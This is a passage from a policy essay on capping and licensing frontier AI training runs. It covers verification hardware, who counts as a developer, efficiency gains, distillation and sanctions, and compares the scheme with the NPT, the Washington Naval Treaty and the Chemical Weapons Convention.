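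China is unlikely to trust a guarantee processor designed in California, and the United States is unlikely to trust one designed in China. One solution is to use two processors, one from each side, and let the device work only when their outputs match. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%.

They would also take one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone slipped n altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

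1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

or 63% for 1,000 devices and almost 100% for the 30,000 needed for a 10²⁶ run in 100 days. But one altered device may be enough to steal a finished model, so this sampling would be much better at preventing secret training than theft.

| Measure | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring chip factories | Feasible now, but no international system exists |
| Finding large data centres by satellite | Works above about 10 megawatts |
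| Checking a chip's location | Feasible but imperfect; Congress has yet to require it |
| Inspectors based permanently on site | US nuclear plants have had them since 1978 |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Prototypes |
| Guarantee processors that rivals both trust | A proposal that builds on existing security chips |

Even if production of the new devices began tomorrow, millions of existing chips would lack them. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these chips and converting some of them.

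### What changes when the list is short

A short list of licensed developers leaves fewer licensed sites to inspect. It also makes any large unlisted cluster suspicious, but only if the authority has registered every large cluster, including those that only serve customers, because the same hardware can also train models. One 2023 estimate counted 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and licensing fewer developers would not close any of them. The authority would have to confirm that each unlicensed site was running only finished models. This is easier than deciding whether a particular training run is acceptable, since any large training run at an unlicensed site would be a violation.

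The disadvantage is that a numerical limit gives outsiders a stronger motive to cheat. Suppose a place at the frontier is worth V to a developer, a licence costs L, and inspectors catch a secret project with probability q. A developer that gets caught loses V and pays a penalty S. Under open licensing, a developer that could qualify gains by cheating only if

q < L/(V + S)

Under a numerical limit, an applicant that the authority has turned away has no lawful way in, so it gains by cheating if

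q < V/(V + S)

With V and S at $10 billion and L at $1 billion, inspectors have to catch at least 5% of cheats to deter them under open licensing, but 50% under a numerical limit. If inspectors catch only 5% under the limit, the penalty has to rise to $190 billion, which few companies could pay. A shorter list of licensed developers would probably also increase V, because a secret developer would have fewer competitors.

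Licensed developers would have more to lose by breaking the rules and an interest in reporting unlicensed rivals. So a short list of licensees probably improves compliance among its members but makes outsiders harder to deter.

### Who counts as one developer?

A limit of three developers would restrict little if each could have ten subsidiaries with their own laboratories. The authority needs a legal definition of a developer that works for companies with shared owners, staff and hardware.

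Chip smuggling gives some idea of how hard enforcement would be. C4ADS had to map the ownership structure behind one importer of $4.6 billion in chips. A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba, according to a *New York Times* report cited in a photo caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A location check would have shown that the chips were in Malaysia, but not who was using them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checks on a chip's location, its user and its use, and a licence system would need all three.

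| Arrangement | How it could defeat the limit | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | A licensee opens several laboratories that each build their own models | Companies under common control share one licence |
| Joint venture | Two licensees set up what is really another developer | The venture trains under one parent's licence, and that parent answers for it |
| Contractor | An unlicensed company does the training and keeps what it learns | Contractors work at inspected sites and keep no weights |
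| Handover | One company trains to the cap and another continues from there | The compute count stays with the model |

The definition of common control has to cover more than majority ownership, because a smaller owner may be able to appoint the managers, and a cloud company may have great influence over a developer that depends on its hardware. European merger law uses the test of whether one company can exercise "decisive influence" over another, which would be a reasonable place to start. But Google has invested in Anthropic and also competes with it. Treating them as one developer would let them pool their work under a single licence, while treating them as two would require the authority to monitor what they shared with each other.

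The definition also determines who can be held liable. If the authority can fine only the subsidiary that did the training, the parent can close it and start another, so the parent has to be liable as well. To identify the parent, the authority would need reliable ownership records, but some countries let owners stay anonymous.

### How quickly the limit wears away

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r each year, a result that needs C₀ FLOP today will need only C₁ after

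t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln r

years. At the threefold rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP will need 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. But Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so that may be the slow case. The tenfold row is just a point in between.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ | H100s for the same result in two years' time (100-day run) |
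|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3,300 |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 300 |
| 60-fold | 13 months | 8 |

At any of these rates, a run that needs a conspicuous data centre today will fit in an ordinary building within two years. The rates are too uncertain for an authority to schedule reductions in the limit years ahead. It would have to keep measuring what small runs can achieve, and it would have more sites to search each time it lowered the limit.

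The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training a model takes less compute. Prices also fall when chips become cheaper, when suppliers accept lower profits, or when a company makes a model smaller. A developer may even use extra training compute to make a small model that is cheap to run.

Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so those with the most compute stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. With a hundred times the compute of a hidden rival, licensed developers would reach each ability about four years earlier at the threefold rate, but only about 13 months earlier at the sixtyfold rate. That could be enough time to repair software before an outsider had a model that could attack it. A lead is much less reassuring for an ability with no good defence, such as designing a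 pathogen.

An authority might try to slow the improvement by restricting research, but small experiments are almost impossible to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. Other research suggests that some of the most important improvements have different effects in large and small runs, so a small secret project might not get their full benefit.

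MIRI's ban would slow efficiency gains more than a licence system would. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of the present level. If the logarithm of efficiency rises in proportion to effort, a 90% reduction would stretch 4.2 years to 42, and 13 months to about 11 years. Under a licence system, the best researchers would keep working for the licensed developers, and some of their discoveries would leak, helping to weaken the limit that makes a licence valuable.

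Developers might also get around the rules through distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, each perhaps too small to need registration. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a capable state might evade such monitoring. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever use home computers to train a model that is very powerful by the standards of its time.

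### Learning from a licensed model

An outsider can also gain capability by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes very little compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the Alibaba model had already been through a large training run, and distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

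How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly reduced their costs and development times. But they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for V3 and R1, and GPT-5 came out months after the first versions of both. The agencies may mean later versions, but they don't say so.

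China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

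Z.AI's recent trouble suggests that it depends significantly on distilling American models. The Business Times reported in November that the company had fallen behind schedule on a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. This is a single anonymous account, but it comes from Z.AI's side, which would have more reason to play down the dependence.

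Distillation is a problem for a licence system because it lets an unlicensed developer benefit from training that only a licensee could do. Aguirre's counting rule would add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, so the distilled model would need a licence too, but an inspector would still have to prove where the training examples came from. Licensees could block suspicious customers or, as the three agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers those customers receive. But some safeguards against concentrated power require licensees to sell cheap access to their best models, and it is hard to distinguish honest customers from those who slowly collect answers to train their own models.

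### Who could punish a great power?

A government can fine a company, revoke its licence or arrest its managers. There are fewer options against a state, and most of those against China depend on the United States, and vice versa.

| Sanction | Who could use it against China | Who could use it against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a developer's licence | Beijing | Washington |
| Withholding chips | The United States and its chipmaking allies | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, if they would risk American protection |
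| Excluding it from trade | The United States with many partners | China with many partners |
| Destroying its AI chips | The United States | China |
| Wider military force | Nobody, without risking nuclear war | Nobody, without risking nuclear war |

**Revocation** only works if the developer's own government is willing to enforce it. An international body could declare a licence void, but it has no police to enforce that decision in California or Hangzhou. Revocation also would not undo a breach. Barnett points out that nobody can currently prove to another country that every copy of a model has been deleted. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a handful, so punishment after training may come too late.

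**Withholding chips** has had some effect on China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of American computing hardware in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that losing this access completely could double the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. That would seriously delay the company but not stop it. Withholding new chips also doesn't take away the ones a country already has. Guarantee processors could disable those chips if their operating licences were not renewed, so neither great power is likely to accept a version that the other can switch off alone.

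**Trade exclusion** hurts both sides. China could respond with its own restrictions. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a team of Chinese researchers drafted a list of 63 technology sectors for possible export controls against the United States and its allies. The list is not a government decision, but it suggests that exclusion would do considerable economic harm to whoever tried it. Countries could cut off a small unlicensed state with much less harm to themselves.

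Plan A addresses this problem with **mutually assured compute destruction**, in which each side could destroy the other's new AI chips if the agreement broke down. Neither side could then expect to win a race by cheating. The threat is more believable than a nuclear one because carrying it out need not kill many people, but for the same reason a nervous government might carry it out too soon.

Mutual destruction also makes hidden chips far more valuable. If both countries declare 10 million chips and one secretly keeps 300,000 more, it has a 3% advantage. If the declared chips on both sides are then destroyed, it has the only chips left. Mutual destruction is therefore a good deterrent only if the search for undeclared chips has already gone well.

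**Force** has worked against weaker states. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, which Aarne and Petrie cite as a case of intelligence agencies finding an undeclared nuclear site. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to act against a violator. That may be right under a universal ban, where governments agree that any large training run is dangerous, but it is less convincing when a few developers are licensed. A government that allows three developers to do such runs evidently thinks the runs can be safe enough, so it would find it hard to justify using force against an unlicensed developer for doing the same.

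## What the NPT's division of states shows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has long had a similar problem, because it lets five states have a weapon it forbids to all other members. It opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Most governments accepted the division, but some of those that rejected it built nuclear weapons.

### How the treaty created two classes

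Article IX(3) of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. Any cut-off between China's first nuclear test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974 would have produced the same five states.

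The two classes have different duties:

- **Article I:** The five must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them.
- **Article II:** All other parties must not make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** Those other parties must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The five have no such duty.
- **Article IV:** Every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it must do so.
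- **Article VI:** Every party must negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons immediately gave up the right to acquire them, in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA. The abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina and also France, although the treaty would let France keep its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed".

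### Did it stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research group CSIS, compares this with what happened. Four states had the weapons in 1963. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, making nine today, although dozens of states could afford to build them.

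Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Of these, China, India and Israel now have nuclear weapons. South Africa built some but dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any.

No state has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections, though Iraq came close. In 1991 coalition forces found a complete weapon design there and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. The agency had mostly inspected what governments declared, so it began to search for undeclared material as well, and 133 countries have since accepted broader inspections.

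It is harder to show that the treaty caused this restraint. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons loses little by joining, so members might have behaved the same way without it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

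In the most careful of the studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty and then compared similar members and non-members. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about 50% of non-members and about 11% of members would pursue them in that time. The comparison can't fully correct for motives, because governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it.

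CSIS concludes that the treaty probably restrained some states, since inspections made secret programmes riskier and gave other governments evidence to act on. That seems reasonable, but the superpowers also did much to support it. The United States protected Germany, Japan and Australia with its own nuclear weapons, and both superpowers pressured their allies. A limit on AI developers might be much less effective without similar cooperation between China and the United States.

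### India's refusal

In 1965 India proposed a treaty that would have treated all states alike. It had good reason to worry about being left without nuclear weapons, because China had attacked it in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. It sought outside security guarantees, found none, and decided in 1968 not to sign the NPT. In May 1998 it carried out five nuclear tests, and Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month.

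Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why nuclear deterrence should work for Western countries but not for India. He pointed out that many states without nuclear weapons were protected by an ally's, while southern Asia and Africa had no such protection. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

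Singh also objected to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it, and they extended it indefinitely after intense American lobbying. Singh argued that this made the five states' arsenals legitimate forever. He wrote that India could have kept its ability to build a bomb without openly exercising that ability if the world had not formally accepted nuclear weapons in this way.

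His account is partly self-serving, since India had tested a device 21 years before the extension. Domestic politics and rivalry with China and Pakistan might well have led it to build weapons even under a fairer treaty. But the treaty gave Indian leaders an argument they could easily defend at home. The Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998) notes that Indian officials had called the system "apartheid" since the late 1960s, and argues that nothing in politics animates people as much as perceived unfairness.

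The punishment was also mild. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan but waived nearly all of them by the end of 1998, and later sought a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with India. India kept its weapons and gained access to nuclear trade that other states had given up weapons to get. Outsiders will notice if a developer that ignores a licensing system later receives similar treatment.

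### Promises to disarm, and ways out

Article VI sets no timetable and requires no specific number of reductions, so the parties can't agree on whether the five nuclear-weapon states are complying with it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must both begin and conclude disarmament negotiations. Scheinman (2021) describes a continuing disagreement in which some governments see the slow progress as bad faith and others blame poor relations among the major powers.

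The evidence on whether the nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise to pursue disarmament is mixed. The world has over four fifths fewer warheads than in the mid-1980s, so the promise has not been empty. But most of the cuts came from the United States and Russia, New START has expired without a successor, and China is enlarging its arsenal.

Article X lets a state leave the NPT with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Its exit shows a weakness in the withdrawal clause more than a complaint about inequality. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, it would be about as long as the 100-day training runs used as examples earlier, so a state could leave and finish a prohibited model before the others had agreed on a response.

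Other critics tried to replace the two classes with a single rule. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, bans the weapons for every party. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A ban can therefore apply equally to every party and still not bind the states that most need to be restrained. MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence has one advantage over the treaty, because the leading states would be giving up something they have not yet built.

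### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty every five years or so and try to agree on a final document. In 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states negotiated in New York for four weeks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus.

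The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue had also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. It would therefore be wrong to treat the three failures simply as votes against dividing states into two classes.

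The negotiations over disarmament are better evidence of the grievance. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about a great deal, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they cooperated to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators removed or weakened passages on a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely.

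Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained that they had expected more flexibility from the five nuclear-weapon states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs. The parties will next review the treaty in 2031.

A short list of licensed AI developers could produce the same behaviour. The companies, or their governments, might compete fiercely but still cooperate to keep others off the list.

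### What caused the grievance?

Four features of the NPT made the inequality hard to accept. The table shows how a licensing system could repeat them.

| Feature | In the NPT | The same mistake in AI licensing |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Only a test before 1967 counts | Only developers active when the rule begins can have a licence |
| No entry rule | Nobody can become a sixth nuclear-weapon state | Newcomers cannot join, whatever safety standard they meet |
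| A duty without a timetable | The parties must negotiate on disarmament | Licensees promise to share benefits or open the list at some later time |
| No expiry | The treaty has been permanent since 1995 | Licences and the limit on their number have no end date |

The fixed date and the lack of an entry rule are worse together. India can't change what it did before 1967, so it can join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. The parties could in theory amend the definition, but this would take a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board, so any one of the original five could block a sixth.

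The end date had given the other states some bargaining power. At the 1990 review, Mexico and several others demanded progress towards a ban on nuclear testing before they would agree to extend the treaty. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, though it has never entered into force. Since the extension, dissatisfied states have only been able to refuse to agree at review conferences or threaten a withdrawal that would usually harm their own security. Losing the end date probably did more lasting damage than choosing 1967 as the cutoff.

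But most states joined despite the grievance. Argentina and Brazil had both abstained in the original UN vote, yet Argentina joined in early 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after the treaty had become permanent. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Nearly every government can therefore accept an unfair limit that still fails to restrain some of the most capable ones.

### Where frontier AI is easier

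Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) considers the technologies too different, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These objections are strongest against a general AI treaty. A licensing system for a few very large training runs is closer to nuclear controls, because the runs depend on scarce equipment.

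That equipment may be easier to control than its nuclear equivalent. Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile, because companies have to keep buying better ones to remain at the frontier. These differences make a limit easier to enforce, but not fairer. Belfield admits that critics could accuse his chip agreement of creating the same unfair divide as the NPT, but says that a state's exclusion need not be permanent if it later meets the standard.

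A licence to train is also easier to take away than a nuclear weapon, because an authority could let it expire without inspectors having to dismantle anything. The former licensee would keep its existing models, however, so expiry could make future training fairer without immediately removing the first licensees' advantage.

A licensing system could also place stricter rules on the privileged group than the NPT does. The NPT sets no maximum for the five nuclear-weapon states' arsenals and requires inspections only in the other states. Under a compute cap, licensed developers would have to stay within the cap and accept inspectors at their sites. Outsiders may find a short list of licensees easier to accept if the developers on it face the strictest rules.

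### Where frontier AI is harder

A fixed date would be much more arbitrary for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Scher expects that outsiders could learn from an open-source community perhaps several months behind the leading laboratories, even if those laboratories kept their methods secret.

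Moving the cutoff date by a few weeks could change who gets a licence. A rule that admitted anyone who had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have admitted nobody on Epoch AI's list in January 2025, but would have admitted xAI a month later. AI negotiators would have several developers arguing over which month to choose, whereas the NPT's negotiators could set their cutoff in a long gap between countries' first nuclear tests.

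Short leads also make exclusion harder to justify. A country seven months behind can reasonably say its developers are nearly ready, so refusing them a licence takes away something they expected to have soon. India had the same complaint about its nuclear option, but few other states were as close to a bomb in 1968.

Money would add to the grievance. Nuclear arsenals are expensive and earn nothing directly, and most states could do without nuclear weapons without giving up an important industry. An AI licence, by contrast, would bring in income from customers around the world. If three licensees split $60 billion in yearly profit equally, each would receive $20 billion, and governments without a licensee would see their own companies paying for the service.

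The NPT could also separate weapons from power stations fairly well. Parties without bombs can generate nuclear electricity, and inspectors can check that they don't divert the fuel. But the same frontier AI model might help with medical research, office work and cyberattacks. Access to it would give outsiders many of the benefits, but they would still depend on a licensee.

In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Article V of the NPT required the parties to make any such benefits available to states without weapons at a low price that excluded research costs. The AI equivalent would be a licensee that sold model access to dependent states at the cost of running the model, and charged its other customers enough to recover the billions it had spent on training. Interest in peaceful explosions faded, so the clause provides no evidence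 of whether dependent states would trust such a promise.

Japan has no nuclear weapons but can rely on American nuclear protection, and Singh complained that India had no equivalent. Access to an ally's AI models could give an unlicensed country similar reassurance. But the American restriction on foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can withdraw access, so unlicensed countries would have reason to doubt a promise of it.

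Governments may also disagree about whether the danger is real. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to demonstrate an existential threat, but that Hiroshima alone did not persuade leaders to stop proliferation. The NPT came 23 years later, after China's 1964 test had surprised both superpowers and given them a common reason to act. Until a comparable shock occurs, states without an AI licence might think the limit is meant to protect the leading companies rather than to prevent a disaster.

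Finally, a limit on AI developers might need a much better record than the NPT's. Scher and colleagues and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cite the nuclear treaty as a precedent, but add that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. They consider the creation of even one superintelligence outside their agreement comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, the limit could not allow four such exceptions. It would have to keep the cooperation not only of capable outsiders that a licensed ally protects, but also of those that feel threatened, as India did.

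## Other treaties that set unequal limits

Before and after the NPT, governments made other agreements that allowed some states more than others or limited how many places could hold something dangerous. The five below had very different results, and the one most like a compute cap is a treaty on battleships.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were building battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the size of each ship and each fleet. No new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. The table shows the treaty's total for each fleet and the number of 35,000-ton ships that would fit within it. The totals come from the treaty's text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*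 (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

A per-run compute cap corresponds only to the 35,000-ton rule. To match the whole treaty, it would also need national quotas.

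The 5:5:3 ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan roughly followed the fleets they already had, so it was a form of grandfathering. The treaty let Britain keep 22 named ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. One of the British ships, HMS *Hood*, was 41,200 tons, well over the new limit. Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted it to scrap. In return, the United States was allowed to finish two more ships and Britain to build two new ones.

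The naval treaty also barred shipyards in the five countries from building oversized warships for anyone else, and barred the five from giving or selling their own warships to a foreign navy. An AI treaty might similarly forbid cloud companies from hosting oversized training runs for outsiders, and forbid licensed developers from handing over model weights. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship to protect it from aircraft and submarines, but in most cases they could not give it bigger guns.

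There were no inspectors, and the five countries only told each other the dates and dimensions of new capital ships and carriers. Nobody could hide a battleship under construction, but a ship's true weight was harder to judge. Japan's Myōkō-class and Italy's Zara-class cruisers both exceeded the weight limit for their type.

### Why Japan accepted less, and why it left

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength because its planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be 50% stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70%, the American fleet would be only 43% stronger than Japan's. At 60%, it would be 67% stronger, so the planners believed the difference between the two ratios could decide a war.

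The head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% anyway. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he recognised limits could help Japan because the Americans would have to reduce their fleet. The United States could easily outbuild Japan in an open race, and Japan's navy already took close to a third of the government's budget.

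Japan also obtained a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for Taiwan and several island groups. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, and its boundary at 110 degrees east left Britain free to build a base at Singapore. But an American fleet sent to fight Japan would have had few places nearby to repair and refuel. Japan accepted fewer ships in return for keeping the other navies' bases at a distance, and was probably safer than it would have been in a naval arms race.

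The treaty largely stopped the competition in battleships, but navies moved to types of ship with no limit on their total, such as cruisers, which only had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches. By the end of the 1920s, Japan had built or started 12 heavy cruisers and the British Empire 15, most of them designed up to the limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting toward its carrier limit.

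A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set total tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the carrier limits to small carriers. The five powers agreed not to start building replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, equal tonnage in submarines and about 70% across the smaller warships combined.

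These better terms still split the Japanese navy. Officers led by Admiral Katō Kanji saw any inferior ratio as a humiliation. Their anger grew in 1931, when a former American code-breaker revealed in a book that his office had read Japan's telegrams during the Washington conference and known Japan would settle for 60%. A nationalist had already shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the London treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds in 1931. Japan occupied Manchuria that year and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations.

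In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every major navy. Britain and the United States refused, partly because they had more than one ocean to defend, so equal totals would have made Japan the strongest power in its own region. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty. One member's notice ended the treaty for all five, so it expired on 31 December 1936, a little over 13 years after taking effect.

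The ratio was probably not the main cause, since a government intent on conquering China would have wanted a larger navy under almost any terms. But as in India's case, the unequal number gave those who wanted to leave an easy argument to make at home.

Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement in March 1936 that dropped the total limits and kept only the limits on each ship, which made it much closer to a compute cap with no limit on the number of developers. A clause allowed larger guns if Japan did not join, and the members soon used it. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

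The main lesson for a compute cap is that limiting one thing can push parties toward substitutes. Navies that could not build more battleships built cruisers, and a developer that cannot train a larger model can similarly use the same chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. Negotiators would need to decide from the start whether to limit those uses too, because the naval powers took eight years to return to the question of cruisers, and by then each had a fleet of them to defend in the negotiations.

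### One small plant for every state

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. Researchers still need small amounts of nerve agents to test protective clothing and antidotes. Each member may therefore run one "single small-scale facility" for Schedule 1 chemicals, the convention's name for the most dangerous group.

The rules are in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. No reaction vessel in the small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres. There are a few exceptions to the single facility:

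- One other plant may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Others may make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it.

The 1-tonne limit covers all of them together, so a state cannot enlarge its allowance by opening more sites.

Every member has this right, but few use it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which carries out the inspections, counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 of the 193 member states at the end of 2024. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) lists 26 in 23 states six years earlier. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 24 states declared plans for 2026, including Iran, Pakistan, Serbia, Singapore, China and the United States.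 Britain's facility is at Porton Down, a military research site that inspectors visited in 2023, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

If all 193 states held a full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3% of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that eight states had declared. Those eight had to destroy their stockpiles and received no lasting privilege for having been first. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

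The small number of facilities makes close inspection possible. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 39% of the Schedule 1 facilities, spending about 21 inspector-days on each visit. It inspected only 3% of the ordinary chemical plants in its largest category, spending about 8 inspector-days on each. Members with equal rights may still be dishonest. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors were still trying to establish the full extent of its programme when its president fled in December 2024.

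The list of chemicals can change, but slowly. Members first amended it in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). They acted only after attackers had used an unlisted nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

Giving each state the same number of licences works here because one tonne is far too little for an arsenal and a licence to make nerve agents earns almost nothing. Those reasons may not apply to AI. A licence at 10²⁷ FLOP would be lucrative, so the share of states wanting one would probably be well above the present one in eight, and even one in eight would mean 24 frontier developers. The same design would be easier to defend with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because each extra licence would add little danger.

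### Two laboratories for smallpox

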